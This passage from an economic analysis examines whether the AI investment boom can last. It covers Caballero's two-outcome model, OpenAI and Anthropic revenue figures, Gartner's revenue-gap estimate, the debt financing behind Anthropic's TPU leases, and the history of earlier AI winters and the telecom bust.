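An early correction resembles an AI winter, except that in this model it lasts until new optimism arrives. A late correction is less like a temporary dip than it first appears, because investment falls and then stays at the lower level. Suppose capital is growing by 2% a year when it passes the threshold. Investment is then 7% of the stock, with 5% replacing worn-out capital and 2% adding to it. At the high outcome, the stock stops growing and only the 5% for replacement remains. The stock is larger by then, but yearly investment is about 14% lower than it was at the threshold. Capital spending could therefore stay below its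 peak for many years after a boom that succeeded. Technical progress and economic growth, which the model leaves out, would probably lift spending past the old peak eventually.

### When only one outcome is possible

Timing matters only if both the high and low outcomes exist. In the May version, Caballero examined what would eliminate one. If AI can do enough human work per unit of capital, it pays for itself even when interest rates are high, and the low outcome disappears. A loss of confidence could then delay the buildup but not permanently prevent it. If AI turns out to be much less useful than expected, the high outcome disappears, and optimism cannot sustain the boom.

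Three other changes can remove the high outcome. Government deficits use up savings that would have paid for AI. Lenders may charge AI builders more as their debts grow. Capital may also become obsolete faster, so it has to earn back its cost sooner.

In the July example, small changes of this kind are enough to eliminate the high outcome. It would vanish if 5.2% of capital wore out each year instead of 5%, or if borrowing costs on all capital rose by about 0.2 percentage points. As a real example of higher borrowing costs, Caballero cites an estimate that off-balance-sheet debt for Meta's Hyperion data center paid at least one percentage point more than comparable Meta debt. That premium is much larger than 0.2 points, but it applies to one project rather than to the whole economy's capital.

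The high outcome would be easier to sustain if AI had much more room to expand before reaching its limit. Owners would become wealthier and interest rates would fall further, so the lowest payout that can support the high outcome would drop from 8.68% towards 5.7%.

The short life of AI chips is a bigger problem. The model assumes that all capital, from office buildings to AI chips, wears out at 5% a year, which is far too low for chips. In the small model, 25% of compute wears out each year. Capital with that rate of wear would have to earn at least 25% of its cost each year to cover replacement, compared with the 8.9% that AI capital earns in the July example. Some AI data centers may earn that much, but the example does not show that two outcomes would exist for them.

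Short equipment lives also mean that less would remain usable after an early correction. After four years without replacement, 82% of the stock would still be in use with 5% wear, but only 37% with 25% wear. Advisor Perspectives' *The AI Bubble’s Shaky Math* (2025) notes that the fiber-optic cable laid during the dot-com boom still works today. Companies could not expect to use their AI chips a quarter of a century later, though the buildings and power connections would last longer than the chips.

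### Saving instead of revenue

In Caballero's model, more AI capital makes its owners richer, they save more, and interest rates fall. This differs from the compute feedback loop because the AI capital never gets better at its work. No company reinvests revenue in research, and no new AI model wins back customers during a slump. Caballero's model therefore leaves out the main reason to expect a slump to be brief.

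The saving feedback probably has little effect so far, because AI revenue is still tiny compared with world output and much of it covers costs rather than going to wealthy owners who save it. AI investment is already large. Caballero cites an estimate that announced and planned US data center projects could cost about $8.2 trillion over 2026–2032, or 2.8% of national output a year, compared with an average of 2.4% for railroads during their buildout. If the model is right, AI is at the stage where investment raises interest rates, and the savings that would later lower them have not yet appeared. A fall in confidence now would count as an early correction.

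Caballero cites as supporting evidence a 2025 study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that yields on long-term US government bonds fall around the release of major AI models. Investors may be expecting AI to lower interest rates in the long run, as Caballero's model predicts. But yields could also fall for other reasons, such as people saving more because they fear losing their jobs to AI. In January, Caballero called the theory "a possibility argument" and did not claim that current valuations are fully rational.

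Even without the saving feedback, there can be a threshold if revenue jumps once AI reaches a certain level of capability. Suppose a data center must earn 35% of its cost each year, 25% to replace worn-out equipment and 10% for investors. Suppose also that it earns 15% until AI models become reliable enough for some widespread use, and 50% after that. If investors withdraw just before AI reaches that point, the industry cannot pay to replace all its chips. If they withdraw just after, it can replace them and still expand. The timing of the correction therefore matters as much as it does in Caballero's model.

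Such a threshold would be easier to hold on to, because knowledge does not wear out as chips do. A lab that had learned how to build a sufficiently good AI model could build another after a crash, probably at a lower cost. *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (2026), a working paper from the Canon Institute for Global Studies, models a related effect. In the model, investors know that the bubble will collapse when the technology matures, but paying bubble prices is still rational. Companies sell shares to the public and can use the money to employ more researchers, whose discoveries remain productive after the collapse.

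If share sales paid for the extra researchers, many would probably lose their jobs when investors stopped buying, as they would in an AI winter. Their discoveries would still make a later recovery cheaper, provided that enough people who understood them stayed in the field or had published their work.

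## What company accounts and loan terms show

How long a boom must depend on optimism is partly determined by how soon revenue catches up with spending. AI revenue has grown very fast but is still small compared with the cost of the chips and buildings. Lenders have provided much of the difference, often because a larger company promised to pay them if the revenue never arrives.

### The revenue record

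You and Bye tracked the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic over almost three years.

| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since the previous date, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |

Growth probably slowed within 2026. The two companies nearly doubled their run rate in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double it again. You and Bye warn against taking these dates too literally, but Anthropic's quarterly accounts also show a slowdown. Its revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026), $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third. Its growth therefore fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

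Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, calculates that Anthropic's run rate rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion at the end of October. If that pace lasted a year, the run rate would grow almost fivefold. You and Bye report $65 billion for the end of July, so the pace over the previous two months was only about 1.7-fold a year. One or two months of run-rate figures are poor evidence of either a boom or a slump.

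Anthropic calculates its run-rate revenue by multiplying usage fees from the past 28 days by 13, multiplying monthly subscription revenue by 12, and adding the two. This method projects one busy month across a whole year. The total can also include fees from customers later found to have broken Anthropic's rules. Anthropic warns in its filing that run-rate growth will slow, perhaps sharply.

The two labs also count sales through cloud platforms differently. Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives. This inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's but makes little difference to their combined growth. If the platforms' cut were 10% of Anthropic's run rate, for example, removing it would lower combined growth between January and August from 3.5-fold to 3.4-fold.

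### Revenue against spending

The four largest hyperscalers are on course to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, about seven times the two labs' August run rate. Spending plans grew during the year. Early in 2026, *X-raying OpenAI's unit economics*, published in the newsletter Exponential View, put big technology companies' commitments for the year at $650 billion.

Comparing AI investment with AI revenue exaggerates the gap between them, because most of the chips do other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ranked posts and advertisements, ran open models and served other cloud customers. When a better ranking system sells more advertisements, companies record the money as advertising revenue, so most counts of AI revenue miss it. The estimate that You and Bye cite for the whole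 generative AI market, about $175 billion a year in June 2026, presumably misses it too.

Some AI revenue depends on investment by the companies that receive it. Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic, which spends some of that money on their clouds. Ehsan notes that this makes it hard to tell how much of the cloud demand would exist without the investment.

Revenue can close the gap only if it keeps growing much faster than spending. According to Epoch AI, hyperscalers' capital spending has grown by about 70% a year. At that rate, the two labs' revenue would match capital spending after about three and a half years if it tripled every year, or after twelve years if it doubled.

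### Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap

The research firm Gartner (2026) estimated in October that data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return on investment. Gartner forecasts at most $3.6 trillion. If the spending continues, owners might have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of it, which means recording in their accounts that the assets will not earn back their cost.

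Much of the gap comes from the 2030 deadline. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects $7.5 trillion of capital spending from 2025 through 2030, approaching $2 trillion a year by 2030. Gartner's $8.5 trillion figure is only $1 trillion higher, so it seems to require nearly all the equipment to have paid for itself by 2030, including chips bought that year.

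A longer deadline gives a very different answer. By a rough calculation, owners would then need about $3.9 trillion by the end of 2030, not far above what Gartner expects them to get, though they would also have to pay for electricity and staff. This assumes that spending rises from $0.5 trillion in 2025 to just under $2 trillion in 2030, for a total of $7.5 trillion. It also assumes that owners recover the cost of each year's equipment, plus a 12% return, in five equal yearly payments starting the following year. Lowering the required return to 8% would only reduce the amount needed to $3.5 trillion.

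Data center owners would still need another $6.5 trillion after 2030, including $1.9 trillion in 2031 alone. The consultancy Bain thinks the market for AI services would have to exceed $6 trillion a year to pay for the infrastructure spending it expects by 2031, according to *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026). That is consistent with the $1.9 trillion figure if data center owners receive about a third of what customers pay. Gartner says its 12% return could arrive at the end of 2032 at the earliest, so under its estimate investors would wait longer than they planned, possibly much longer.

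The revenue forecast is the weakest part of the estimate because it depends heavily on when growth slows, which nobody can predict to within a year. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic end 2026 with a combined run rate of $120 billion, roughly Anthropic's October figure plus OpenAI's from August. If that rate triples in 2027, doubles in 2028, and grows 50% in 2029 and 25% in 2030, they will take in $2.8 trillion over those four years. If the slowdown starts a year sooner, with the rate only doubling in 2027, they will take in half as much, $1.4 trillion.

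Gartner also assumes that less than half of AI revenue will go to companies that own significant infrastructure, because most AI companies rent it, but the rent they pay also goes to owners. Based on figures in Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025 and had revenue of $4.5 billion. Owners received about one and a half times what Anthropic's customers paid, and investors made up the difference. Investors cannot cover this gap forever, but for now customer revenue understates what owners receive.

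The published figures are also inconsistent. Hong reports a forecast of $4.4 trillion in total AI revenue, of which no more than 30% would count towards the infrastructure. That is at most about $1.3 trillion, well below the published $3.6 trillion. One figure may cover a single year and another several years.

Gartner expects spending on rented AI infrastructure to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, according to Gibson's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026). That would be too little for most providers to recover their costs before their chips become outdated, so Gartner predicts that over 80% of neoclouds, the companies that rent out this infrastructure, will lose their independence by 2030. At a steady growth rate, the spending would total about $460 billion over the four years. Anthropic alone expects to incur $451.6 billion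 under its existing purchase commitments and leases by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Either Gartner counts most such deals in another category or its forecast is far too low.

Gartner assumes that spending is fixed in advance, as several of the growth models do. In practice, companies that saw trillions of dollars of losses coming would build less, and the write-downs would be smaller. Rivalry could keep them building, though. *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk* (Dina, 2026) quotes Gartner analyst Will Sommer on the providers: "All of them want to be the full-stack. They can't all be." Golub warned of this overbuilding in markets where the winner takes most.

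### Why loop strength is hard to measure

OpenAI's revenue grew by about 0.8% for each 1% of extra computing power. This fits both of the small model's cases, so OpenAI's record doesn't show how strong the loop is.

Anthropic's figures for early 2026 give a much higher ratio of 1.3, above the threshold of 1 at which the loop would reinforce itself. Its compute spending reportedly doubled between the first and second quarters, from about $3 billion to $6 billion, while revenue grew 2.4-fold. But Anthropic could hardly have trained a new model on the extra chips and sold it widely within three months. More likely, demand for existing models was soaring and Anthropic rented more chips to meet it, in which case the ratio reflects revenue driving compute rather than compute producing better models.

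Serving more customers with existing models can also raise the ratio. When a lab is short of chips, its revenue grows about as fast as the number of chips available to serve customers, so the ratio is close to 1 even if the models barely improve.

Revenue also grows as more people adopt existing models. Suppose revenue grows 2.5-fold in a year while compute grows 3.4-fold, as in the small model's boom. The logarithm of revenue growth divided by the logarithm of compute growth is 0.75. If wider adoption of the previous year's models would have raised revenue by 50% anyway, the ratio for the remaining revenue growth is only 0.42. These two values are almost exactly the loop strengths in the small model's slow-recovery and fast-recovery cases.

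Adoption's real contribution could be even larger. You and Bye argue that if the two labs' revenue passed $300 billion a year by August 2027 and their models then stopped improving, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. That would mean revenue more than tripled without better models.

Over the year to September 2026, the number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose about twelvefold, from over 950 to over 11,900. Quarterly revenue also rose about twelvefold, so revenue per large customer hardly changed. This suggests that growth came mainly from new customers, but it isn't conclusive, since many of the 11,900 were probably small customers who began spending more because the models had improved.

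Subtracting all the growth that comes from adoption would remove too much. You and Bye ask whether each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption. If coding agents brought in companies that would never have paid for a chatbot, then the spread of those agents is an effect of the compute that made them possible, and should count toward loop strength even if it takes years to appear.

If a supplier delivered one lab's chips six months late, an analyst could get better evidence by comparing that lab's later models and revenue with those of a rival whose chips arrived on time. An analyst could also track the same customers before and after a new model's release, to separate increased spending by existing customers from spending by new ones. The labs have this customer data but have strong commercial reasons not to publish it.

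### What customers pay for

Loop strength may also change as models improve. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a frontier developer that spends exponentially more on training with a "meek" developer that spends the same amount every year. Both benefit from better chips and methods. If the meek developer's effective compute grows by a factor of *a* each year and the frontier developer's by a larger factor *b*, the gap between them after *t* years is

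*P(b^t C) − P(a^t C)*

Here *C* is the effective compute both start with and *P* is some measure of performance. Fogelson and colleagues call *P* "meek" if this gap always shrinks to zero in the long run and "mighty" if it does not. Any measure with a ceiling, such as a benchmark score out of 100, is meek. A smoothly behaved measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

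Whether an ability has an upper limit can depend on how the buyer measures it. An engineer who wants a coding agent to get one-hour tasks right will eventually see no difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, because neither can succeed more than 100% of the time, but one who wants to hand over the longest possible task will keep preferring the expensive model, because task length has no such limit.

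AI labs' revenue depends on what their customers want. The small model assumes that 1% more effective compute always raises revenue by a fixed percentage. But if customers mostly want a fixed set of tasks done well, revenue has a ceiling and loop strength eventually falls towards zero. More compute would then earn almost nothing extra, and investment could shrink permanently even without a panic. Fogelson and colleagues therefore call AI revenue "a singularly important metric" and ask for more research on how it grows with compute investment. They note that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the cost, as it has so far.

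Their equations also suggest that the link between effective compute and revenue could be weak without jumps in usefulness. Under a common scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. If customers paid twice as much for half as many errors, 1% more effective compute would raise revenue by about 0.15%, well under the 0.4% in the small model. The link would be stronger if fewer errors opened up new uses, as happened with coding agents.

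Competition could keep the best models valuable even under a ceiling. If a contract goes to whichever model is best, a tiny lead wins it. Such contests would explain why each lab has a strong reason to buy compute even when the industry as a whole gains little from it, though Fogelson and colleagues leave them out of their framework.

### Profit now or better models later

A lab that has trouble raising money can improve its accounts quickly by doing less research. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated what OpenAI earned and spent from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its leading model. They counted all of OpenAI's products and revised their figures in March 2026.

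| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Compute for running the models | $4 billion |
| Staff outside research | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

After paying for compute, OpenAI had about $2 billion left, a gross margin of around 30%. Other running costs used up nearly all of that, and OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. GPT-5 therefore earned far too little in the four months before OpenAI replaced it to cover the $5 billion spent on research. Competition had shortened that period, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months.

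Sevilla and colleagues do not conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment. Some of the research will improve later models, and a good model attracts customers and investors even if it loses money. Their estimate of GPT-5's research cost is somewhat arbitrary, because no clear line separates work on one model from work on the next. But the comparison shows how a lab can lose billions of dollars while each of its models brings in more than it costs to run.

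Without research spending, OpenAI would have roughly broken even before its payments to Microsoft. It could have saved more by limiting free use, which took 40–50% of the compute used to run its models, though some free users later start paying.

Anthropic is already close to breaking even. According to Ehsan, it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Halving the $9.7 billion it spent on research computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year would have added almost $5 billion to its profit. By its preferred measure, which leaves out some costs, Anthropic made a profit of $2.5 billion in the third quarter, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, described the quarter as profitable on that basis. The net loss was $23.3 billion, nearly all of it from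 changes in the value of notes and similar claims on its shares. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable, citing its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half.

A lab that cuts research spending can lose more money than it saves if its growth depends on that research. Suppose a lab has revenue of $10 billion a quarter and spends 40% of it on serving customers and another $7 billion on research, so it loses $1 billion. If it cuts research to $3 billion, it earns a profit of $3 billion. But if weaker models slow its growth from 30% to 10% a quarter, over the next year it saves $16 billion on research and forgoes about $18 billion of gross profit. By the end of that year its revenue is about half what it would have been, so the gross profit it forgoes each quarter keeps growing.

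In practice, the harm would take longer to appear, because models already in development would still be released. For the first few quarters the research cut would look like a success, and investors who had demanded it might conclude that the research had been wasteful.

How much a lab loses by cutting research spending also depends on whether its rivals cut too. Rivals may overtake the models of a lab that cuts alone within months and take its customers. If a general shortage of money forces every lab to cut, none of them overtakes the others and each keeps its customers for longer, so the labs could stay in business through a slump while AI progress slowed for everyone. But Google could keep paying for research out of its search business, and the other labs would then have to spend money they lack or fall behind.

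A lab can move chips from research to customers within weeks, but it may not be able to stop paying for them. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, almost all for computing. That is about eleven times its October run rate. Kahn points out that these commitments could sharply reduce its margins if demand slowed. Cutting research would then help only if customers wanted to use the freed chips.

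### Borrowing against future revenue

Lenders began funding Anthropic's expansion well before the company could have afforded it alone. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American data centers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) links nearly $50 billion of debt to this plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in 2026. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for chips and $15.2 billion for buildings.

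AI XPV Platform, a company created for the deal, is the borrower rather than Anthropic. Its lenders are funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, Apollo's rival Blackstone, and banks. It uses the money to buy racks of TPUs, Google's AI chips, with a total power of more than one gigawatt, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

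The lenders release the loan in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they are never owed much more than the racks originally cost. Around $24 billion is due to be released by summer 2027. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has guaranteed most of the loan. The debt is split into three tranches, or layers, with different interest rates and levels of protection.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee | Repaid |
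|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

B lenders earn 2.75 percentage points more than A2 lenders because they lack Broadcom's guarantee and are repaid last. Epoch AI treats this gap as the most the guarantee could be worth, since the two effects can't be separated. On the $24 billion in A2, the gap comes to $660 million a year.

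The difference also hints at how likely lenders thought a default was. If they expected B to lose everything in an Anthropic default and A2 to lose nothing, the extra interest would compensate them for a default risk of 2.75% a year, or about 13% over five years. Their real estimate was probably lower, because lenders also want a reward for taking any risk at all. They did not expect Anthropic to collapse, whatever they thought of AI valuations.

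Anthropic's revenue has so far grown enough to justify the loan. If Anthropic repays the whole debt over five years at an average interest rate of 6%, it will pay about $8 billion a year. That was almost its entire revenue run rate when it announced the plan, but is a tenth of its run rate in October 2026. A rule tying investment to current revenue would have prevented the loan, leaving Anthropic with fewer chips when demand for its coding agents surged.

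Financing for the buildings depends on a longer chain of commitments. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, an AI data center operator, which rents five sites from separate project companies. Those companies pay the lenders, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders provided $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest for Lake Mariner, a site TeraWulf is developing. Google's support there begins only when each lease does, so until a building is finished, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to complete it. In return for its support, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

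Anthropic leases the chips for five years, but Fluidstack rents the Lake Mariner buildings for ten. During the last five years of the building lease, the building lenders depend on someone wanting to fill the site with another generation of chips.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The evidence is good, but it comes from one company during a period of easy credit, and credit tightened in autumn 2026. The conclusion also depends on the guarantors. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way through 2028. If every gigawatt needed as large a guarantee as in the first deal, the guarantees would exceed $500 billion. Lenders might then doubt the guarantors, or B-type lenders would have to take on a much larger share.

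### Who loses if revenue falls short

Anthropic's shareholders would take the first losses. The company held $131 billion in October, and its planned share sale could raise up to $64 billion more. Its commitments through 2030 average about $106 billion a year. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year and all of it went towards those commitments, the $131 billion would cover the shortfall for about five years, or about two if revenue halved. Salaries and other costs would shorten both periods. The payments will probably rise over time, so the early years would be easier to cover than the average suggests.

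Anthropic could also end some contracts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an agreement to rent computing from SpaceX, xAI's parent company, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Cancelling would save Anthropic $15 billion a year and reduce SpaceX's revenue by the same amount. A shortfall would therefore affect suppliers with flexible contracts long before it affected lenders.

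If Anthropic stopped paying for the TPUs, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. After a sale, the A1 and A2 lenders are repaid first, and Broadcom covers any shortfall on those two tranches, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The table shows who would lose if Anthropic defaulted when the debt was at its peak of $34.5 billion. The debt builds up in stages and then shrinks as Anthropic pays, so a default at any other time would involve less debt.

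| Sale price of the racks | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $31 billion | nothing | nothing | $3.5 billion |
| $17 billion | $13 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |
| $5 billion | $25 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |
| nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The B lenders would lose everything unless the racks sold for more than $30 billion, which is unlikely for used chips in a forced sale. The other lenders are safe in almost every case, as long as Broadcom can pay. Broadcom would have to pay just as its chip sales were probably falling. Cape Fear Advisors found the details of this debt spread across four other companies' filings, so an investor who read only Anthropic's accounts could easily miss how much depends on Broadcom.

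If Anthropic's value fell, Google would lose as a shareholder, supplier and guarantor of data center leases. Amazon's second-quarter profit in 2026 included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. The same fall would reverse some of that gain and threaten Amazon's cloud sales. Neither company would go bankrupt, but both are among the largest builders of data centers, and losses on this scale would give them a reason to build less.

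The lenders' and guarantors' losses would depend heavily on why Anthropic's revenue had fallen. If its customers had moved to OpenAI or Google, there would still be demand for the chips, and Broadcom could probably lease them to someone else at a decent price. If customers had cut back on AI in general, Anthropic would be trying to leave its contracts at the same time as its rivals, and the racks would fetch very little.

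## What earlier AI winters and investment busts show

Customers have cut back on AI in general once, in the late 1980s. The AI winter of the 1970s involved hardly any customers, because governments paid for nearly everything. The closest match to today's borrowing and construction is the telecom boom that went bust after 2000.

### The 1970s: sponsors without customers

In the 1960s ARPA (later renamed DARPA), the US Defense Department's research agency, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, according to Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. ARPA held no formal competition and asked for no specific results. Researchers had promised a lot. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to do any job in an organisation.

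The first funding cuts each hit a single line of research. American funding for machine translation largely ended after a government panel criticised the field in 1966. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech, and it planned to fund five more years after that. One resulting program, HARPY, came close to the targets and may have beaten them, but DARPA and the researchers had not fully agreed beforehand on how to test it. DARPA stopped after the first five years and did not fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984, as the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes. IBM and other companies continued speech research in the meantime.

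A single report caused most of the damage to AI research in Britain. In 1973 the Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill, who found that no part of the field had made the impact its researchers had promised. According to Communications of the ACM, the council wanted the report to justify withdrawing money from the laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. The report was therefore partly a result of lost confidence as well as a cause of it. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, estimates that British AI took ten years to recover. The recovery came with new government money from the Alvey program, which began in 1983.

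The American cuts were milder. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct military use. Congress soon dropped the rule, but the department kept following it (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, then demanded milestones and practical products. The computing office's budget stayed flat under him, and the share going to basic research fell from about 60% at the start of the 1970s to about 40%. Adjusted for inflation, DARPA's total budget fell steadily from 1970 to 1976 and was still below its 1970 level in 1979.

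The American downturn of the 1970s looks more like a squeeze than a collapse. The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford barely fell, although SRI, a research institute that had specialised in robots, suffered more. The AI interest group of the computing society ACM grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, and the society's magazine concludes that there was no general AI winter in those years. Membership measures interest rather than paid research, so its growth does not rule out job losses at the leading labs. Still, the definition of an AI winter seems to fit Britain but not the United States.

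Neither country had a feedback loop between AI revenue and investment, because the labs sold almost nothing. A disappointing result could affect their budgets only by changing the opinions of a few officials. Those opinions later improved for reasons that had little to do with AI revenue. Robert Kahn took over DARPA's computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow, and by 1982 the budget had reached $82 million.

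### The 1980s: expert systems and Lisp machines

The next boom, in expert systems, did have customers. These programs applied rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. The best known, XCON, turned orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into manufacturing plans. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

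Some start-ups sold tools for building expert systems. Others sold Lisp machines, workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers then used. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985. Much of the start-ups' money came from venture investors buying shares rather than from lenders.

Governments also invested in AI. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year project to build computers with human intelligence, and American researchers used the threat to argue for more money. DARPA responded in 1983 with Strategic Computing, a program it expected to cost $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised that the program would produce a self-driving army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles.

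At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, within five years, Strategic Computing collapsed, every start-up failed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He thought this unlikely, but mentioned that some people were already calling this scenario the "AI Winter".

The next table compares the National Research Council's figures for federal AI research funding with sales at Symbolics, the largest maker of Lisp machines.

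| Year | Federal AI funding | Symbolics' product revenue (fiscal year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $106 million | |
| 1985 | $157 million | |
| 1986 | $252 million | $102 million |
| 1987 | $257 million | $82 million |
| 1988 | $274 million | $56 million |

Sales fell first. Symbolics lost 45% of its product revenue in two years, while federal funding rose by 9%. Its revenue from training, consulting and other services doubled to $25.5 million, but that was far too little to offset the lost product revenue.

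Phillips puts the whole Lisp machine market at $200 million in 1986, with Symbolics holding 58% of it. One rival, Lisp Machines Inc., went bankrupt in April 1987. By then most people who wanted a Lisp machine already had one, and ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp at about half the price. Those companies had many more customers and could spend more on research, so the Lisp machine makers could not stay ahead for long. Symbolics had also signed ten-year leases in 1986 on offices for staff it expected to hire. It struggled to find tenants to take over the leases, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

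Some of Symbolics' lost revenue had come from the government. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, in *Symbolics, Inc*, link part of the fall to the end of missile-defense work, which had led DARPA to fund many projects that used the company's machines. Total federal AI funding was still growing, but that did not help Symbolics because its own customers had lost their grants.

The software disappointed customers for different reasons. Companies that had bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists had to hire other specialists to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff for this, and few companies could afford as many, especially after a shortage of AI experts had driven up wages. The systems were also brittle, giving unreliable answers to any question slightly outside their rules. The business never grew very large, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*, a recollection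 by someone who worked with AI vendors at the time.

Hype alone does not explain why expert systems failed. Communications of the ACM compares them with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people doubted, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold both in the same years. Relational databases became standard in large companies, and one of their sellers, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses.

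### From lost sales to lost research money

The commercial collapse soon affected research. In autumn 1987 Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. Roland and Shiman attribute the change of mood there partly to the fall in Lisp machine sales and partly to start-ups that had not delivered products as fast as their investors expected. Schwartz also had doubts about the technology, because he thought each expert system worked through clever programming for one narrow task and no general principle connected them.

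Schwartz gave each contractor on the West Coast fifteen minutes or less to justify its funding. Two start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, were building a general-purpose expert system for DARPA, and Schwartz told them to expect no more funding once their contracts ended. Teknowledge closed its research division when the money ran out. Strategic Computing's budget fell from $132 million in 1988 to under $100 million by 1990, and DARPA had already abandoned the self-driving vehicle. By 1993 the program had disappeared from the budget, and much of its work had moved to supercomputing.

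Basic research continued to lose funding in the 1990s. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. This 37% fall was serious, but much smaller than the total loss of funding McDermott had imagined. By 1995, DARPA was also spending about $60 million a year on applied work in intelligent systems and software.

Part of this was a revenue loop. Symbolics earned less, so it cut staff and restrained research spending. Falling sales also made officials more sceptical, and they cut funding even for researchers who had never sold anything. This change in officials' beliefs probably mattered more than the lost revenue, because government grants paid for far more of the research than Lisp machine sales did.

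In today's loop, more computing power makes AI systems better, but it did little to improve expert systems. DARPA had hoped that faster computers would let AI programs handle harder problems. The faster computers arrived, but Roland and Shiman conclude that the programs still did not scale. People had to write the rules one at a time, and adding rules made a system harder to manage.

In the small model, an industry with a weak loop recovers quickly towards a path that better methods and cheaper chips keep pushing upwards. This slump could be long despite a weak loop because expert systems had no such path. Investors had overestimated what the technology could do, and spending fell to a level that suited it better. Roman and Bertolotti compare their simulated busts with the 1980s, but the two are therefore more alike in the shape of the fall than in its cause.

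How long the winter lasted depends on the measure used. Communications of the ACM describes a two-decade slump. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and no AI researcher won a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. Both measures depend heavily on what gets called AI. The revival of neural networks, the technology behind today's models, was usually called machine learning, according to a later column in Communications of the ACM. American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, partly because rules on patenting software loosened. AI funding in South Korea also grew in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

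### The telecom bust after 2000

Unlike either AI winter, the telecom boom of the late 1990s involved a lot of debt and construction. After the United States opened its telephone markets to more competition in 1996, old and new companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for the internet.

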